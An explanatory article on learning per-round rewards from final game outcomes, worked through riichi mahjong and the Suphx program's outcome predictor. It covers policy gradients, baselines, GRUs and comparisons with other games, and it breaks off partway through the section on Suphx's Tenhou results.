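# Learning round-by-round rewards from the final results of multi-round games

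## Background: multi-round games, reinforcement learning and sequence models

A multi-round game is a series of separate deals or turns, each with its own score, that ends in a single reward based on the total. Japanese mahjong, Yahtzee and many forms of rummy have this structure. Such games are difficult for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards, because the reward that matters arrives only once, after many rounds and often more than a hundred decisions. One remedy is to predict the final reward after every round and use the change in that prediction as the reward for the round. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a mahjong program of the same name. The method draws on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, statistics and neural networks, which are convenient to explain using mahjong.

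### Riichi mahjong and its payout

Riichi mahjong is the Japanese form of mahjong, played by four people. The set has 136 tiles, four copies each of 34 kinds. Each player holds 13 tiles that the others cannot see, and on each turn draws a tile and discards one. The aim is to complete a hand, normally four sets (three or four of a kind, or a run of three) and a pair. The first player to do so wins the round and collects from 1,000 to 48,000 points, depending on the patterns in the hand (rules summarised in Ogami, 2025, *Efficient Performance Estimation for Mahjong Players*).

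If the winner drew the tile that completed the hand, all three opponents pay. If the winner claimed it from another player's discard, that player alone pays the full amount. Every discard carries some risk, so much of the skill in mahjong lies in giving up on a hand and discarding only safe tiles. If the wall of tiles runs out before anyone wins, players who were one tile short of a complete hand collect a small sum from those who were not.

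A round is one deal, played until someone wins or the tiles run out, and the round score is the points a player gains or loses in it. A game is a series of rounds. Under the European Mahjong Association's *Riichi Rules for Japanese Mahjong* (2025), which uses the word "hand" for a single deal, a game has at least eight rounds because each player must be dealer twice. A dealer who wins, or who is one tile short of winning when the tiles run out, stays dealer, and each repeat adds a round. On Tenhou, the Japanese online platform that supplies most of the data for mahjong research, games usually last 8 to 12 rounds and each player starts with 25,000 points.

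The number of rounds a player has won is irrelevant at the end. Only the accumulated points count, and on Tenhou they count only through the order in which they place the four players. This single payout by placement is the game reward. Equim, the developer of the mahjong program Mortal, gives the scale for a full-length game in Tenhou's top room, for a player ranked 7 dan (the dan grades run upward, as in judo), as follows:

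| Final placement | Game reward |
|---|---|
| 1st | 90 |
| 2nd | 45 |
| 3rd | 0 |
| 4th | −135 |

All the worked examples from here on use this scale. Four equally strong players each finish in each place a quarter of the time, so each of them expects

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(90 + 45 + 0 - 135) = 0.$$

The differences in reward between adjacent places are very unequal. Rising from second to first adds 45, while falling from third to fourth subtracts 135. Average placement is therefore a poor guide to average reward. In *Mahjax*, Nishimori, Okano and colleagues (2026) measure their mahjong agents by average placement, which is 2.5 for equal players. A player who finishes second and third equally often averages 2.5 and gains an average of 22.5 a game. A player who finishes first and last equally often has the same average placement but loses an average of 22.5 a game.

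The reward also varies widely from game to game. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is about 84 points for an average player, which is large compared with the differences in skill between strong programs. The developers of the mahjong program *TanyaoDojo* played 100,000 games, scored on the same scale, to establish that their best version trailed a strong opponent by 4.66 points a game, plus or minus about half a point.

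### States, policies and values

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. A program called the agent observes its environment and takes an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then receive a reward, which is a number. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

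In mahjong, the actions are mostly discards, along with decisions to claim a tile or to declare that one's hand is nearly complete. A player sees only part of the full state. Li and colleagues estimate that at an average decision, more than $10^{48}$ arrangements of the hidden tiles are consistent with what the player can see. In practice, "state" means the information the program receives, such as its own tiles, everyone's discards and the scores.

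The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

Later rewards are often multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a task of fixed and known length does not need a discount factor. A mahjong game varies a little in length but always ends, so the factor can stay at 1, and first place is worth 90 however many rounds the game lasts.

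Three further quantities describe what to expect from a state under a given policy. The value $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

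Suppose that in the last round a player can discard a safe tile, which leads to an average game reward of 50, or a risky one, which leads to an average of 20. The policy picks the safe tile two times in three. The value of the state is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 50 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 20 = 40$, so the advantage of the safe tile is $+10$ and that of the risky tile is $-20$. The negative advantage shows that discarding the risky tile is a mistake, even though it leads to a positive average reward.

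### The policy gradient

In modern systems the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. A policy-gradient method plays games with the current network and then moves the weights in the direction that should raise the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the step, so actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and those that turned out worse become less probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to supervised learning in which the labels are the agent's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

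The agent does not know the true advantages. The oldest version of the method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the observed return $G_t$ in their place. This is right on average but very noisy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) traces the noise to the fact that $G_t$ depends on everything that happens until the end of the episode, including later actions and rewards that have little to do with the action under review. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$, commonly an estimate of $V(s)$, from the return. Subtracting it does not shift the average gradient, because

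$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The two discards illustrate what the baseline does. Suppose the probability that the policy discards the safe tile is the logistic function of a single weight, so a higher weight makes the safe tile more likely. When this probability is two thirds, the gradient of the log-probability is $\tfrac{1}{3}$ for the safe tile and $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the risky one. For simplicity, assume each discard always brings its average reward.

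| Discard played | How often | Step without baseline | Step with baseline 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2/3 | $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 50 = 16.7$ | $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 = 3.3$ |
| Risky | 1/3 | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 20 = -13.3$ | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot(-20) = 13.3$ |
| Average | | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The average step is the same in both columns. Without the baseline, however, every game with the risky discard pushes the policy toward repeating it, because 20 is positive, and the more frequent safe discards have to outweigh this error. With the baseline, every game pushes the policy toward the safe discard.

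A baseline removes the part of the return that the agent could have predicted before it acted, but later luck and mistakes still affect the return of every earlier action. Working out which actions contributed to a return is called the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

### Regression and the conditional average

Predicting a payout before the game ends is a task for supervised learning, which fits a model to examples that include the right answer. When the answer is a number, the task is called regression, and the model is usually judged by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over the examples.

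This choice of measure determines what the model learns to output. Take all the games that look the same to the model at some point, with the same description $x$. They go on to end differently, but the model has to give a single number $c$ for all of them. Write $m$ for the average game reward $R$ among these games. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-c)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-m)^2 \mid x\big] + (m-c)^2 ,$$

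because the cross term, $2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}[R-m \mid x]$, is zero. The model has no influence over the spread of outcomes around $m$. It can only shrink the last term, and that term vanishes when $c = m$. The best prediction under squared error is therefore the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[R \mid x]$.

Suppose players in a certain position go on to finish first 40% of the time, second 30%, third 20% and last 10%. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average reward, $36 + 13.5 + 0 - 13.5 = 36$, which no player ever receives. Its error is 4,374, compared with 7,290 for predicting the most likely reward, 90. To minimise the average absolute error instead, the model would predict the median, 45.

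Because the prediction is an average over everything that $x$ leaves out, even a perfect model has errors. Ogami trained a network on Tenhou games from 2011 to 2014 to predict final placement from the standings after a round, with the four places coded as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Its mean squared error on unseen games was 0.77. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1.25, so using the standings removed a little under 40% of the error. Some of the remaining error surely comes from luck in later rounds, which no model could predict from the standings, and some may come from flaws in the network, but the error figure can't be used to separate the two.

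### Sequence models: GRU and LSTM

The rounds of a game form a sequence, and its length varies. An ordinary feed-forward network takes an input of fixed size, so it has no natural way to accept three rounds in one case and eleven in another. A recurrent network handles this by taking in one round at a time and carrying a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x_k).$$

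Here $x_k$ describes round $k$, for example by its score, the running totals and the dealer's position. The network applies the same function $f$, with the same weights, at every step. A final layer turns $h_k$ into a prediction, so the network can make a prediction after every round using only the rounds played so far.

A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden state at each step, and early information tends to fade. Training suffers as well, since the corrections that should reach the early steps shrink on their way back through the later ones. Gated networks ease both problems. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the network computes a candidate state $\tilde h_k$ from the new input and the old state, and then mixes old and new:

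$$h_k = (1 - z_k)\, h_{k-1} + z_k\, \tilde h_k .$$

The update gate $z_k$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state, which the network recomputes at every step. If an entry is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.2, a gate of 0.1 moves the entry to 0.7 and a gate of 0.9 moves it to −0.1. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Training sets the weights behind both gates, so nobody has to specify by hand what to keep.

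The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older and slightly more elaborate. It keeps a memory cell separate from the hidden state and has three gates, which control erasing from the cell, writing to it and passing its content on. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each step can draw directly on all earlier inputs instead of relying on a single running state to summarize them.

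Li and colleagues chose a GRU for their predictor. Ogami's network has no recurrence and uses only the situation after the latest round. In mahjong, this loses less information than one might expect, because the running totals already include the points from earlier rounds.

### Expert logs and self-play

One of the two sources of games a mahjong program can learn from is expert logs, which are records of games between strong human players. Tenhou publishes logs from its top room, which admits only players of 7 dan and above. Ogami used about 910,000 games from 2015 to 2021, and *Mortal S42*, a 2026 version of Mortal, started with 1,105,845 from 2020 to 2025. A log contains the deals, draws, discards and claims of every round, the points that changed hands, and the final placements, but no assessment of the players' decisions. Researchers can use logs to train a network to predict how games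 end or to imitate the players. Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate players using 15 million recorded discards, and it chose the same tile as the human 76.7% of the time.

In self-play, the program produces its own data by playing against copies of itself and updates its policy from the results. It can try things that no human in the logs did, and may become stronger than the players it first imitated. Li and colleagues started with imitation, then used self-play with a policy gradient. According to Nishimori and colleagues, other leading mahjong programs have also pre-trained on human games before using reinforcement learning, and learning the game from scratch remains underexplored.

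The simulator that Nishimori and colleagues built can now run up to two million steps a second on eight graphics processors, under slightly simplified rules. But however fast the games run, the learner receives only a single reward of 90, 45, 0 or −135 at the end of each one. A round that uses all 70 tiles of the wall gives each player 17 or 18 turns, so a full game can easily contain more than a hundred discards. In a ten-round game, the learner has to work out from that single reward which decisions were good.

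## Why neither the final result nor the round score teaches a player well

The two obvious signals for training a mahjong program are the game reward and the round score. Li and colleagues rejected both when they designed Suphx. The game reward reflects what the player wants, but every round of a game receives the same reward. The round score belongs to a single round, but a player who maximises it will sometimes finish the game in a lower place. How serious these problems are depends on what the learner can observe and how the payout is calculated.

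### Hidden scores, simple sums and placements

In a multi-round game, credit assignment starts with deciding how much each round contributed to the game reward. The problem takes three forms.

In the first, the learner sees only the final total. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) calls this outcome supervision, as opposed to process supervision, in which the learner sees a reward for every step. If the hidden rewards add up to the total, the learner can often work them out from the totals of several games. Suppose there are three kinds of round, A, B and C, and each kind always earns the same hidden reward. If a game of A and B totals 5, a game of A and C totals 7, and a game of B and C totals 6, the rewards must be 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) applies the same idea to noisy rewards. Each game gives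 one equation, and least squares finds the step rewards that come closest to satisfying all of them.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program that collects its own data can get stuck if it first fits the hidden rewards and then explores based on that fit. If the fitted rewards are wrong, they may steer the program away from the games that would correct them. The paper's algorithm instead estimates rewards and values together.

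In the second form, the learner sees the round scores and the payout is simply their sum. Here nobody needs to learn a round reward, because the game already supplies one:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[s_1 + \dots + s_K] = \mathbb{E}[s_1] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[s_K].$$

When the final result is the sum of the round scores $s_k$, every policy has the same expected total whether the learner receives the scores one at a time or all together at the end, so the best policy is also the same. Solo Yahtzee is close to this case, and mahjong would be too if the players settled up at a fixed price per thousand points. One round may still affect the next, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for this because the return from a decision onward includes the later scores.

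Mahjong on Tenhou has the third form. The learner sees every round score, but the final reward is a non-linear function of the total, so equal changes in points can change the reward by different amounts. In a close last round, 100 points can separate third place from fourth, a difference of 135 in reward. A player with a large lead can lose 10,000 points and still receive the first-place reward of 90.

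### The cost of a shared reward

Suppose a player makes good decisions for nine rounds, then loses 12,000 points on a bad discard in the tenth and drops from second place to last. The game reward is −135. A policy-gradient learner without a baseline multiplies the gradient for every discard in the game by −135, so it makes the good discards from the first nine rounds less likely along with the bad one. It also reinforces any mistakes the player makes in a game it goes on to win.

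A simple model shows how much this costs. Let the game reward be the sum of ten independent contributions, one per round, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(X_1) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(X_{10}) = 10\,\sigma^2 .$$

The standard deviation of the mahjong game reward is about 84, which gives a variance of 7,056, or about 706 per round if split evenly over ten rounds. The standard error of an average over $n$ games is $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}/n}$. To estimate the average result of a certain way of playing round three with a standard error of one point, the learner therefore needs 7,056 games if it has only the game reward. It would need about 706 if it could observe round three's contribution by itself. Placement is not a sum of independent parts, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide for mahjong.

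A baseline that perfectly predicts the game reward at the start of round $k$ removes the variance due to earlier rounds and leaves $(11-k)\,\sigma^2$. The remaining variance falls from ten times a round's own variance in the first round to one times in the last, with an average of 5.5 times.

Theoretical work on learning from recorded games finds the same factor. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider games of $H$ steps, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1. A learner that sees only the totals needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ games to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's expected total. Seeing each step's reward reduces this by a factor of $H$, or tenfold for ten-step games. Their proof uses a chain with one state and two actions at each step, and deterministic transitions. The extra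 games are therefore needed entirely because the $H$ rewards are summed into one number, not because of exploration or unpredictable transitions.

The penalty can be far larger when the payout is not a sum. Ren and Xie also consider a payout of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and prove that a learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ games, because almost none of the recorded games contain useful information. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps in which the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step-by-step rewards, it grows only as the square of the number of features. Mahjong is probably much easier to learn from than either example, since all four placements are common and every game provides some information about the play.

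The worst drawback of the game reward is that learning from it takes many games. It doesn't mislead the learner on average. In the additive model, the other nine rounds contribute the same amount on average whether the player handled round three well or badly, so over many games the difference in average game reward converges on the true effect of round three. If a decision also changes later rounds, the game reward correctly includes that effect.

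The learner has to be able to play enough games in a practical amount of time. In a training run by Nishimori and colleagues, the program played and learned from 100 million steps in about 5.8 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 4,800 steps a second. If a full game takes about 500 steps among the four players, the program plays around ten games a second and finishes 7,056 games in about twelve minutes. That is fast enough for settling one question about one round, but training a mahjong policy means settling such questions for an enormous variety of hands and scores.

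### When a player should lose points

The round score has much less noise from other rounds, but it can reward the wrong choice. Suppose that at the start of the last round the four players have 34,000, 31,000, 20,000 and 15,000 points, and that the player in third place is the dealer, so a win by anyone else ends the game. The leader can tell that a certain discard will let the last-placed player win a hand worth 1,000 points. The leader would then finish first with 33,000 points. Playing on instead gives the leader a 60% chance of winning 5,200 points and a 40% chance of losing 3,900 to the player in second place, who would then take first.

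Next, take a player in last place with 15,000 points, while the others have 33,000, 30,000 and 22,000. The player is not the dealer and can complete a hand worth 1,000 points. Accepting the win ends the game with the player still last. Suppose that refusing it gives a one-in-five chance of an 8,000-point hand, which would lift the player to third, and otherwise the player loses an average of 2,000 points and stays last.

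| Last-round decision | Average round score | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gives up 1,000 points | −1,000 | 90 |
| Leader plays on | +1,560 | 72 |
| Last-placed player accepts the cheap win | +1,000 | −135 |
| Last-placed player refuses it | 0 | −108 |

In both situations, a learner that maximises the round score makes the wrong choice. More games would only make it more confident in that choice.

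Li and colleagues handled the low-scoring win by giving Suphx a rule that, in the last round, stops it from declaring a win that would leave it with the lowest total. The leader's concession is harder to write as a rule because it depends on choosing among ordinary discards, so the policy network has to learn it.

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, analysed this conflict in a toy version of robot soccer. A match lasts 120 steps, and at each step the team chooses one of three plays:

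| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

To maximise its average goal difference, the team should choose the balanced play at every step, which wins 44.2% of matches and loses 44.2%. The policy that maximises wins minus losses also uses the other two plays, even though both lose goals on average. Under this policy, the team attacks when it is behind near the end and defends when it is ahead, and it wins about 50% of matches and loses 35%. McMillen and Veloso repeated the comparison on 5,000 random variants in which the opponent was always more likely to score. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the goal-maximising policy averaged −0.066 and the policy that maximises wins minus losses averaged +0.197.

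One way to find the optimal policy is to add the current score and the time remaining to the state, and set every reward to zero except the one for the final result. If the scoring probabilities are known, a computer can then solve the problem exactly by working backwards from the end of the match. This helps less when a program has to learn by playing, because its only reward comes at the end.

### Learning from round scores alone

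Points and placement conflict mostly near the end of a game. In the first round, when everyone has 25,000 points, gaining points nearly always improves a player's chances of a high placement. A player may therefore be able to learn most of mahjong from round scores, including how to build a hand and when a discard is too dangerous.

Zhao and Holden (2022), in *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a program called Meowjong for the three-player version of the game. They first trained its networks to imitate strong players, using 50,000 rounds from Tenhou's top table. They then improved the discard network with REINFORCE over 400 rounds of self-play, with the round score as the only reward. To measure the gain, they played thousands of single rounds between the versions before and after self-play:

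| Version tested | Two opponents | First | Last | Drawn rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation only | 18.5% | 18.5% | 44.6% |
| After self-play | Imitation only | 57.0% | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Imitation only | After self-play | 5.6% | 60.9% | 5.9% |

This is a large improvement from very little self-play, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the round score. Zhao and Holden's algorithm uses the round score as the program's reward, yet elsewhere they describe the training target as the probability of winning rather than the round score. They also report that the average score stayed about level during training while the win rate rose, which is odd for a program learning to maximise its score.

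Testing on single rounds cannot reveal the weakness of round scores, because no player has a lead to protect or a last place to escape. Zhao and Holden say that Meowjong lacks the skill of deliberately losing a round when it is in the lead, and suggest adding it with a GRU or an LSTM. Nishimori and colleagues' simulator offers full games, which they say require long-term planning such as defending one's rank, but they too have trained and tested their agents only on single rounds.

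### Score and victory as goals in other games

The same question arises in a simpler form in other games, where a program can learn either to win or to win by as much as possible. In Go, learning to win seems clearly better. Pasqualini and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, trained a program for the small 9×9 board on the final score difference, using the training procedure of SAI, an existing program that had learned from wins and losses. The new program stopped improving about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a gap at which it would win fewer than one game in 5,000 against SAI. A strong amateur who studied its play found that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

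This is surprising, because Go involves no luck, and a perfect score-maximiser would win every position that can be won. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that a program's errors of judgement have the same effect as luck. Like McMillen and Veloso's soccer team, the program should prefer positions with uncertain outcomes when it is behind and avoid them when it is ahead. Training on the score difference doesn't teach it to do either.

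Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles to build a map, gave the opposite result. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a program that chooses moves by simulating possible continuations. The version that judged simulations by score difference won 93 of 100 games against the version that judged them by win or loss. This is likely because both ran only 400 simulations, and so few wins and losses barely distinguish one move from another, while score differences still do.

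In the Chinese card game DouDizhu, some card combinations, called bombs, raise the number of points at stake. *DouZero* (2021) found that agents trained on points earned more points than agents trained on wins, but won less often. An agent trained on wins has no reason to save its bombs, because the stakes don't affect its reward.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes that programs trained only on wins play slack moves once victory looks certain, and that these moves occasionally add up until the program loses its advantage. In *SAI* (2019), Morandin and colleagues had two strong amateurs review games by Leela Zero, a Go program trained on wins, and by the program SAI, set to aim for high scores. Against the same weak opponent, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games and SAI won 194, but Leela Zero won by smaller margins and made more suboptimal moves.

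One compromise is to make the score a secondary goal. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* does this by ranking outcomes, for example by placing any win above any loss and larger wins above smaller ones. In mahjong, a ranking would discard the sizes of the payouts, including the heavy penalty for last place. The alternative is to add a bonus for points to the game reward. In the example of the leader, playing on earns 2,560 more points on average but 18 less in game reward, so any bonus above about 7 per thousand points would wrongly favor playing on. For the last-placed player, the limit is 27. The value of a thousand points depends on the four totals and the number of rounds left, so no fixed bonus can match it throughout a game.

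## Predicting the final reward from expert games and paying each round the change

Logs of finished games can be used to estimate what a thousand points are worth in different situations, which nobody could specify by hand for every case. For example, many recorded players have entered the last two rounds with a narrow lead, and their final placements give the average game reward from that position. Li and colleagues trained a network on such logs to predict the game reward after every round. During self-play, they then rewarded Suphx after each round with the change in the prediction instead of the points it had won or lost.

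### Training the outcome predictor

Suphx plays with five networks. One chooses discards. The other four decide whether to declare riichi (announce a hand that is one tile short of complete and stake 1,000 points on it) and whether to form a run, a triplet or a set of four when the chance arises. The outcome predictor, $\Phi$, is a separate network that never chooses a move and receives no information about anyone's tiles. For each round $k$, its input $x^k$ includes:

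- the score of the round
- the accumulated score so far
- the dealer's position
- the counter of repeat deals
- the counter of riichi stakes.

A two-layer GRU takes in the rounds in order, and two fully connected layers turn its hidden state into a single number, the predicted game reward.

The training data are logs of top human players on Tenhou. Each log supplies one example per round, all with the same target. If a player finished second in a nine-round game, the first round alone has the target 45, the first two rounds together have the target 45, and so on up to the complete game. For a game with $K$ rounds and game reward $R$, the loss is the average squared error of its $K$ predictions,

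$$L = \frac{\big(\Phi(x^1)-R\big)^2 + \big(\Phi(x^1,x^2)-R\big)^2 + \dots + \big(\Phi(x^1,\dots,x^K)-R\big)^2}{K},$$

and training minimises the average of $L$ over all the games in the logs. Dividing by $K$ gives every game the same weight. Without it, a twelve-round game would count for half as much again as an eight-round one.

The conditional average minimizes squared error, so with enough logs $\Phi$ should approach the average game reward of strong players whose games had gone the same way so far. Li and colleagues don't report how many logs they used for the predictor or its error on unseen games, so it is hard to tell how close $\Phi$ came to that average.

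The round reward is the prediction after the round minus the prediction before it:

$$r_k = \Phi(x^1,\dots,x^k) - \Phi(x^1,\dots,x^{k-1}).$$

Li and colleagues shorten this to $\Phi(x^k)-\Phi(x^{k-1})$. They do not specify the prediction before the first round, and the loss does not train it, since the shortest example already contains one round. For four equally strong players, the natural choice is 0. Ogami, who used the same differences to measure the skill of human players, set the prediction before the first round to the average placement, 2.5, and the prediction after the last round to the player's actual placement.

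### A worked game

Suppose a game lasts four rounds. The predictions are 0 at the start and 30, 10 and 70 after the first three rounds, and the player finishes first.

| Round | Round score | Total afterwards | Prediction before | Prediction after | Round reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8,000 | 33,000 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| 2 | −3,900 | 29,100 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | +12,000 | 41,100 | 10 | 70 | +60 |
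| 4 | −1,000 | 40,100 | 70 | 90 (actual payout) | +20 |
| Sum | +15,100 | | | | +90 |

The round rewards add up to the final reward because every prediction between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once.

In the last round, the player lets an opponent win a low-scoring hand, losing 1,000 points but securing first place. Training on round scores would treat this as a loss, although the round reward is +20. Training on the game reward alone would credit all four rounds with 90, including the second, in which the player's position worsened. The predictions also imply that 1,000 points are worth 3.75 in reward in the first round and 5 in the third.

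The loss for this game is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(60^2 + 80^2 + 20^2 + 0^2) = 2{,}600,$$

if the prediction after the last round is exactly 90. The error of 80 after round two looks bad, but it does not count against the predictor. Players in that position may well average 10, and this one happened to do much better.

The gain in precision follows from a short calculation. Suppose $\Phi$ is the exact conditional average for the players whose games the learner is using. Then nothing in the earlier rounds indicates whether the next round reward will be positive or negative, so its expected value given those rounds is zero. The covariances between round rewards therefore vanish, and

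$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(r_1) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(r_K).$$

In a ten-round game, a round reward has on average a tenth of the variance of the game reward, as in the additive model. That model assumes that the rounds contribute independently to the result. Here the formula requires only an exact predictor, and it also holds for placement payouts. Rewards probably vary much more in late rounds of close games than in early ones.

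The credit assignment problem remains within a round, because a single reward covers all of a player's discards. The reward also depends on the luck of the deal, and Li and colleagues note that winning with an easy starting hand should earn less than it does. They suggest training a second network that has access to every hidden tile, so that the learner could get feedback after each state instead of once a round.

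### Whether the predictor needs the earlier rounds

Mortal, the open-source mahjong program, has a predictor modelled on that of Suphx, also with a GRU. It makes its prediction as a round begins. Its inputs are the four players' scores, the number of the round within the game, the counter of repeat deals and the riichi stakes still on the table, for the current round and all earlier ones. A user of the program, wongsingfo, in *Why we need the features of all rounds to predict the final reward?*, objected that the earlier rounds should be irrelevant. The players shuffle the tiles before every deal, so two games with the same scores, round number and counters should lead to the same average placement, however they got there:

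$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x^1,\dots,x^k] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x^k].$$

The question received two replies. The writer of one, evidently Mortal's developer, was not sure of the answer and had followed Suphx because the method had worked there. This person suggested replacing the GRU with two ordinary layers of the same size and comparing the results. The writer of the other argued that players tend to keep to one strategy throughout a game, so earlier rounds help predict how they will play in later ones.

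Both the objection and the second reply can be right, because they make different assumptions about the players. Two players might each have 25,000 points after four rounds, one after winning and losing several high-scoring hands and the other after hardly gaining or losing anything. If all players use the same strategy, the two have the same prospects. If the first player habitually takes risks, both first and last place become more likely for them, and the heavy penalty for last place lowers their average reward. A predictor given the history can learn this difference, but its output then depends on who is playing as well as on the position.

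The history may also be useful in Suphx because the inputs that Li and colleagues list do not include the round number. Each player is dealer at least twice, so the dealer's position alone does not show whether the game has just begun or is half over. A GRU can infer this from the sequence of dealers, but a network given only the latest round cannot. Mortal's predictor receives the round number directly, so it does not need the history for this purpose.

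Ogami's predictor shows that a network without history is workable. It has 1,165 inputs, of which 13 describe the scores, the dealer and the counters. The other 1,152 indicate whether a win at one of 16 common hand values would change each player's placement, depending on who wins and who loses points. These inputs give the network the point thresholds at which placements change, which it would otherwise have to learn. But Ogami did not train a recurrent version on the same games, so we can't tell from the error of 0.77 how much the history would have helped.

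Keeping the history requires only a small predictor. In *Mahjong AI*, Mateces published a program built on Mortal together with its predictor. The predictor's file is 2.2 megabytes, while the main network's is 132 megabytes.

### Suphx with and without the predictor

Li and colleagues tested the predictor by training a series of agents that differ by one component at a time:

| Agent | Training | Reward in self-play |
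|---|---|---|
| SL | Imitation of strong players | None |
| RL-basic | SL, then self-play | Round score |
| RL-1 | SL, then self-play | Change in predicted game reward |
| RL-2 | SL, then self-play with oracle guiding | Change in predicted game reward |

In oracle guiding, the agent starts self-play with access to all the hidden tiles, and the training program gradually removes this information until the agent has only what a normal player can see. Training each of the three self-play agents on 1.5 million games took two days on 44 graphics processors. Self-play changed only the discard network, because the other four would have improved less.

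For the test, Li and colleagues generated a million games at random and had each agent play all of them against three copies of SL-weak, an under-trained version of the imitation agent. Using the same games for every agent removes much of the luck of the deal from the comparison. They measured the results by stable rank, Tenhou's gauge of long-term strength:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{5n_1 + 2n_2}{n_4} - 2 ,$$

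where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_4$ are the numbers of first, second and last places. The formula gives the dan grade at which a player would neither rise nor fall. Tenhou's penalty for last place is $15(d+2)$ points at grade $d$, which makes 135 at 7 dan and 180 at 10 dan. If first place earns 75 points and second place 30, gains and losses balance when $75n_1 + 30n_2 = 15(d+2)\,n_4$, and solving for $d$ gives the formula.

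Each added component raised the stable rank. RL-basic beat SL, RL-1 beat RL-basic, and RL-2 beat RL-1. Li and colleagues show the results in a box plot but don't state the sizes of the gains in the text. To draw the plot, they sampled 800,000 of the million games a thousand times and recomputed the stable rank for each sample. The boxes therefore show the variation due to luck in the test games, which is small with so many games. They don't show how much the results would vary if the same agent were trained again from a different random start, and there seems to have been only one training run per agent.

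The improvement from RL-basic to RL-1 is the best evidence for the method in mahjong, since the two agents differ only in their reward. However, RL-basic was trained on the round score, and Li and colleagues did not train an agent on the game reward, which they argue is too coarse a signal. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having a reward for each round and how much from aiming at placement instead of points. With 1.5 million games, an agent trained directly on the game reward might also have beaten RL-basic.

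In one last-round position, the program has a large lead and a good hand. RL-basic keeps its chance of winning the round by discarding a tile that nobody has discarded in that round, which risks letting an opponent win with it. RL-1 and RL-2 instead discard the same kind of tile that the previous player just discarded, which is safe. RL-1 gives up little by doing this, because it is already in first place and winning the round would add almost nothing. This is the leader's dilemma from the earlier example, and the learned reward produces the right choice without a special rule. Li and colleagues picked this single position to illustrate the change in play, so it does not indicate how often the two rewards lead to different discards.

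### Suphx on Tenhou

Suphx then played 5,760 games against people in Tenhou's expert room, which took about four months according to Ogami. The stronger phoenix room admits only humans. Li and colleagues compared the results with those of two earlier programs, Bakuuchi from the University of Tokyo and NAGA from the Japanese company Dwango, and with the pooled games of human players who had reached 10 dan. Neither earlier program had used reinforcement learning at the time. A player's deal-in rate is the proportion of rounds in which they discard the tile that completes an opponent's hand.

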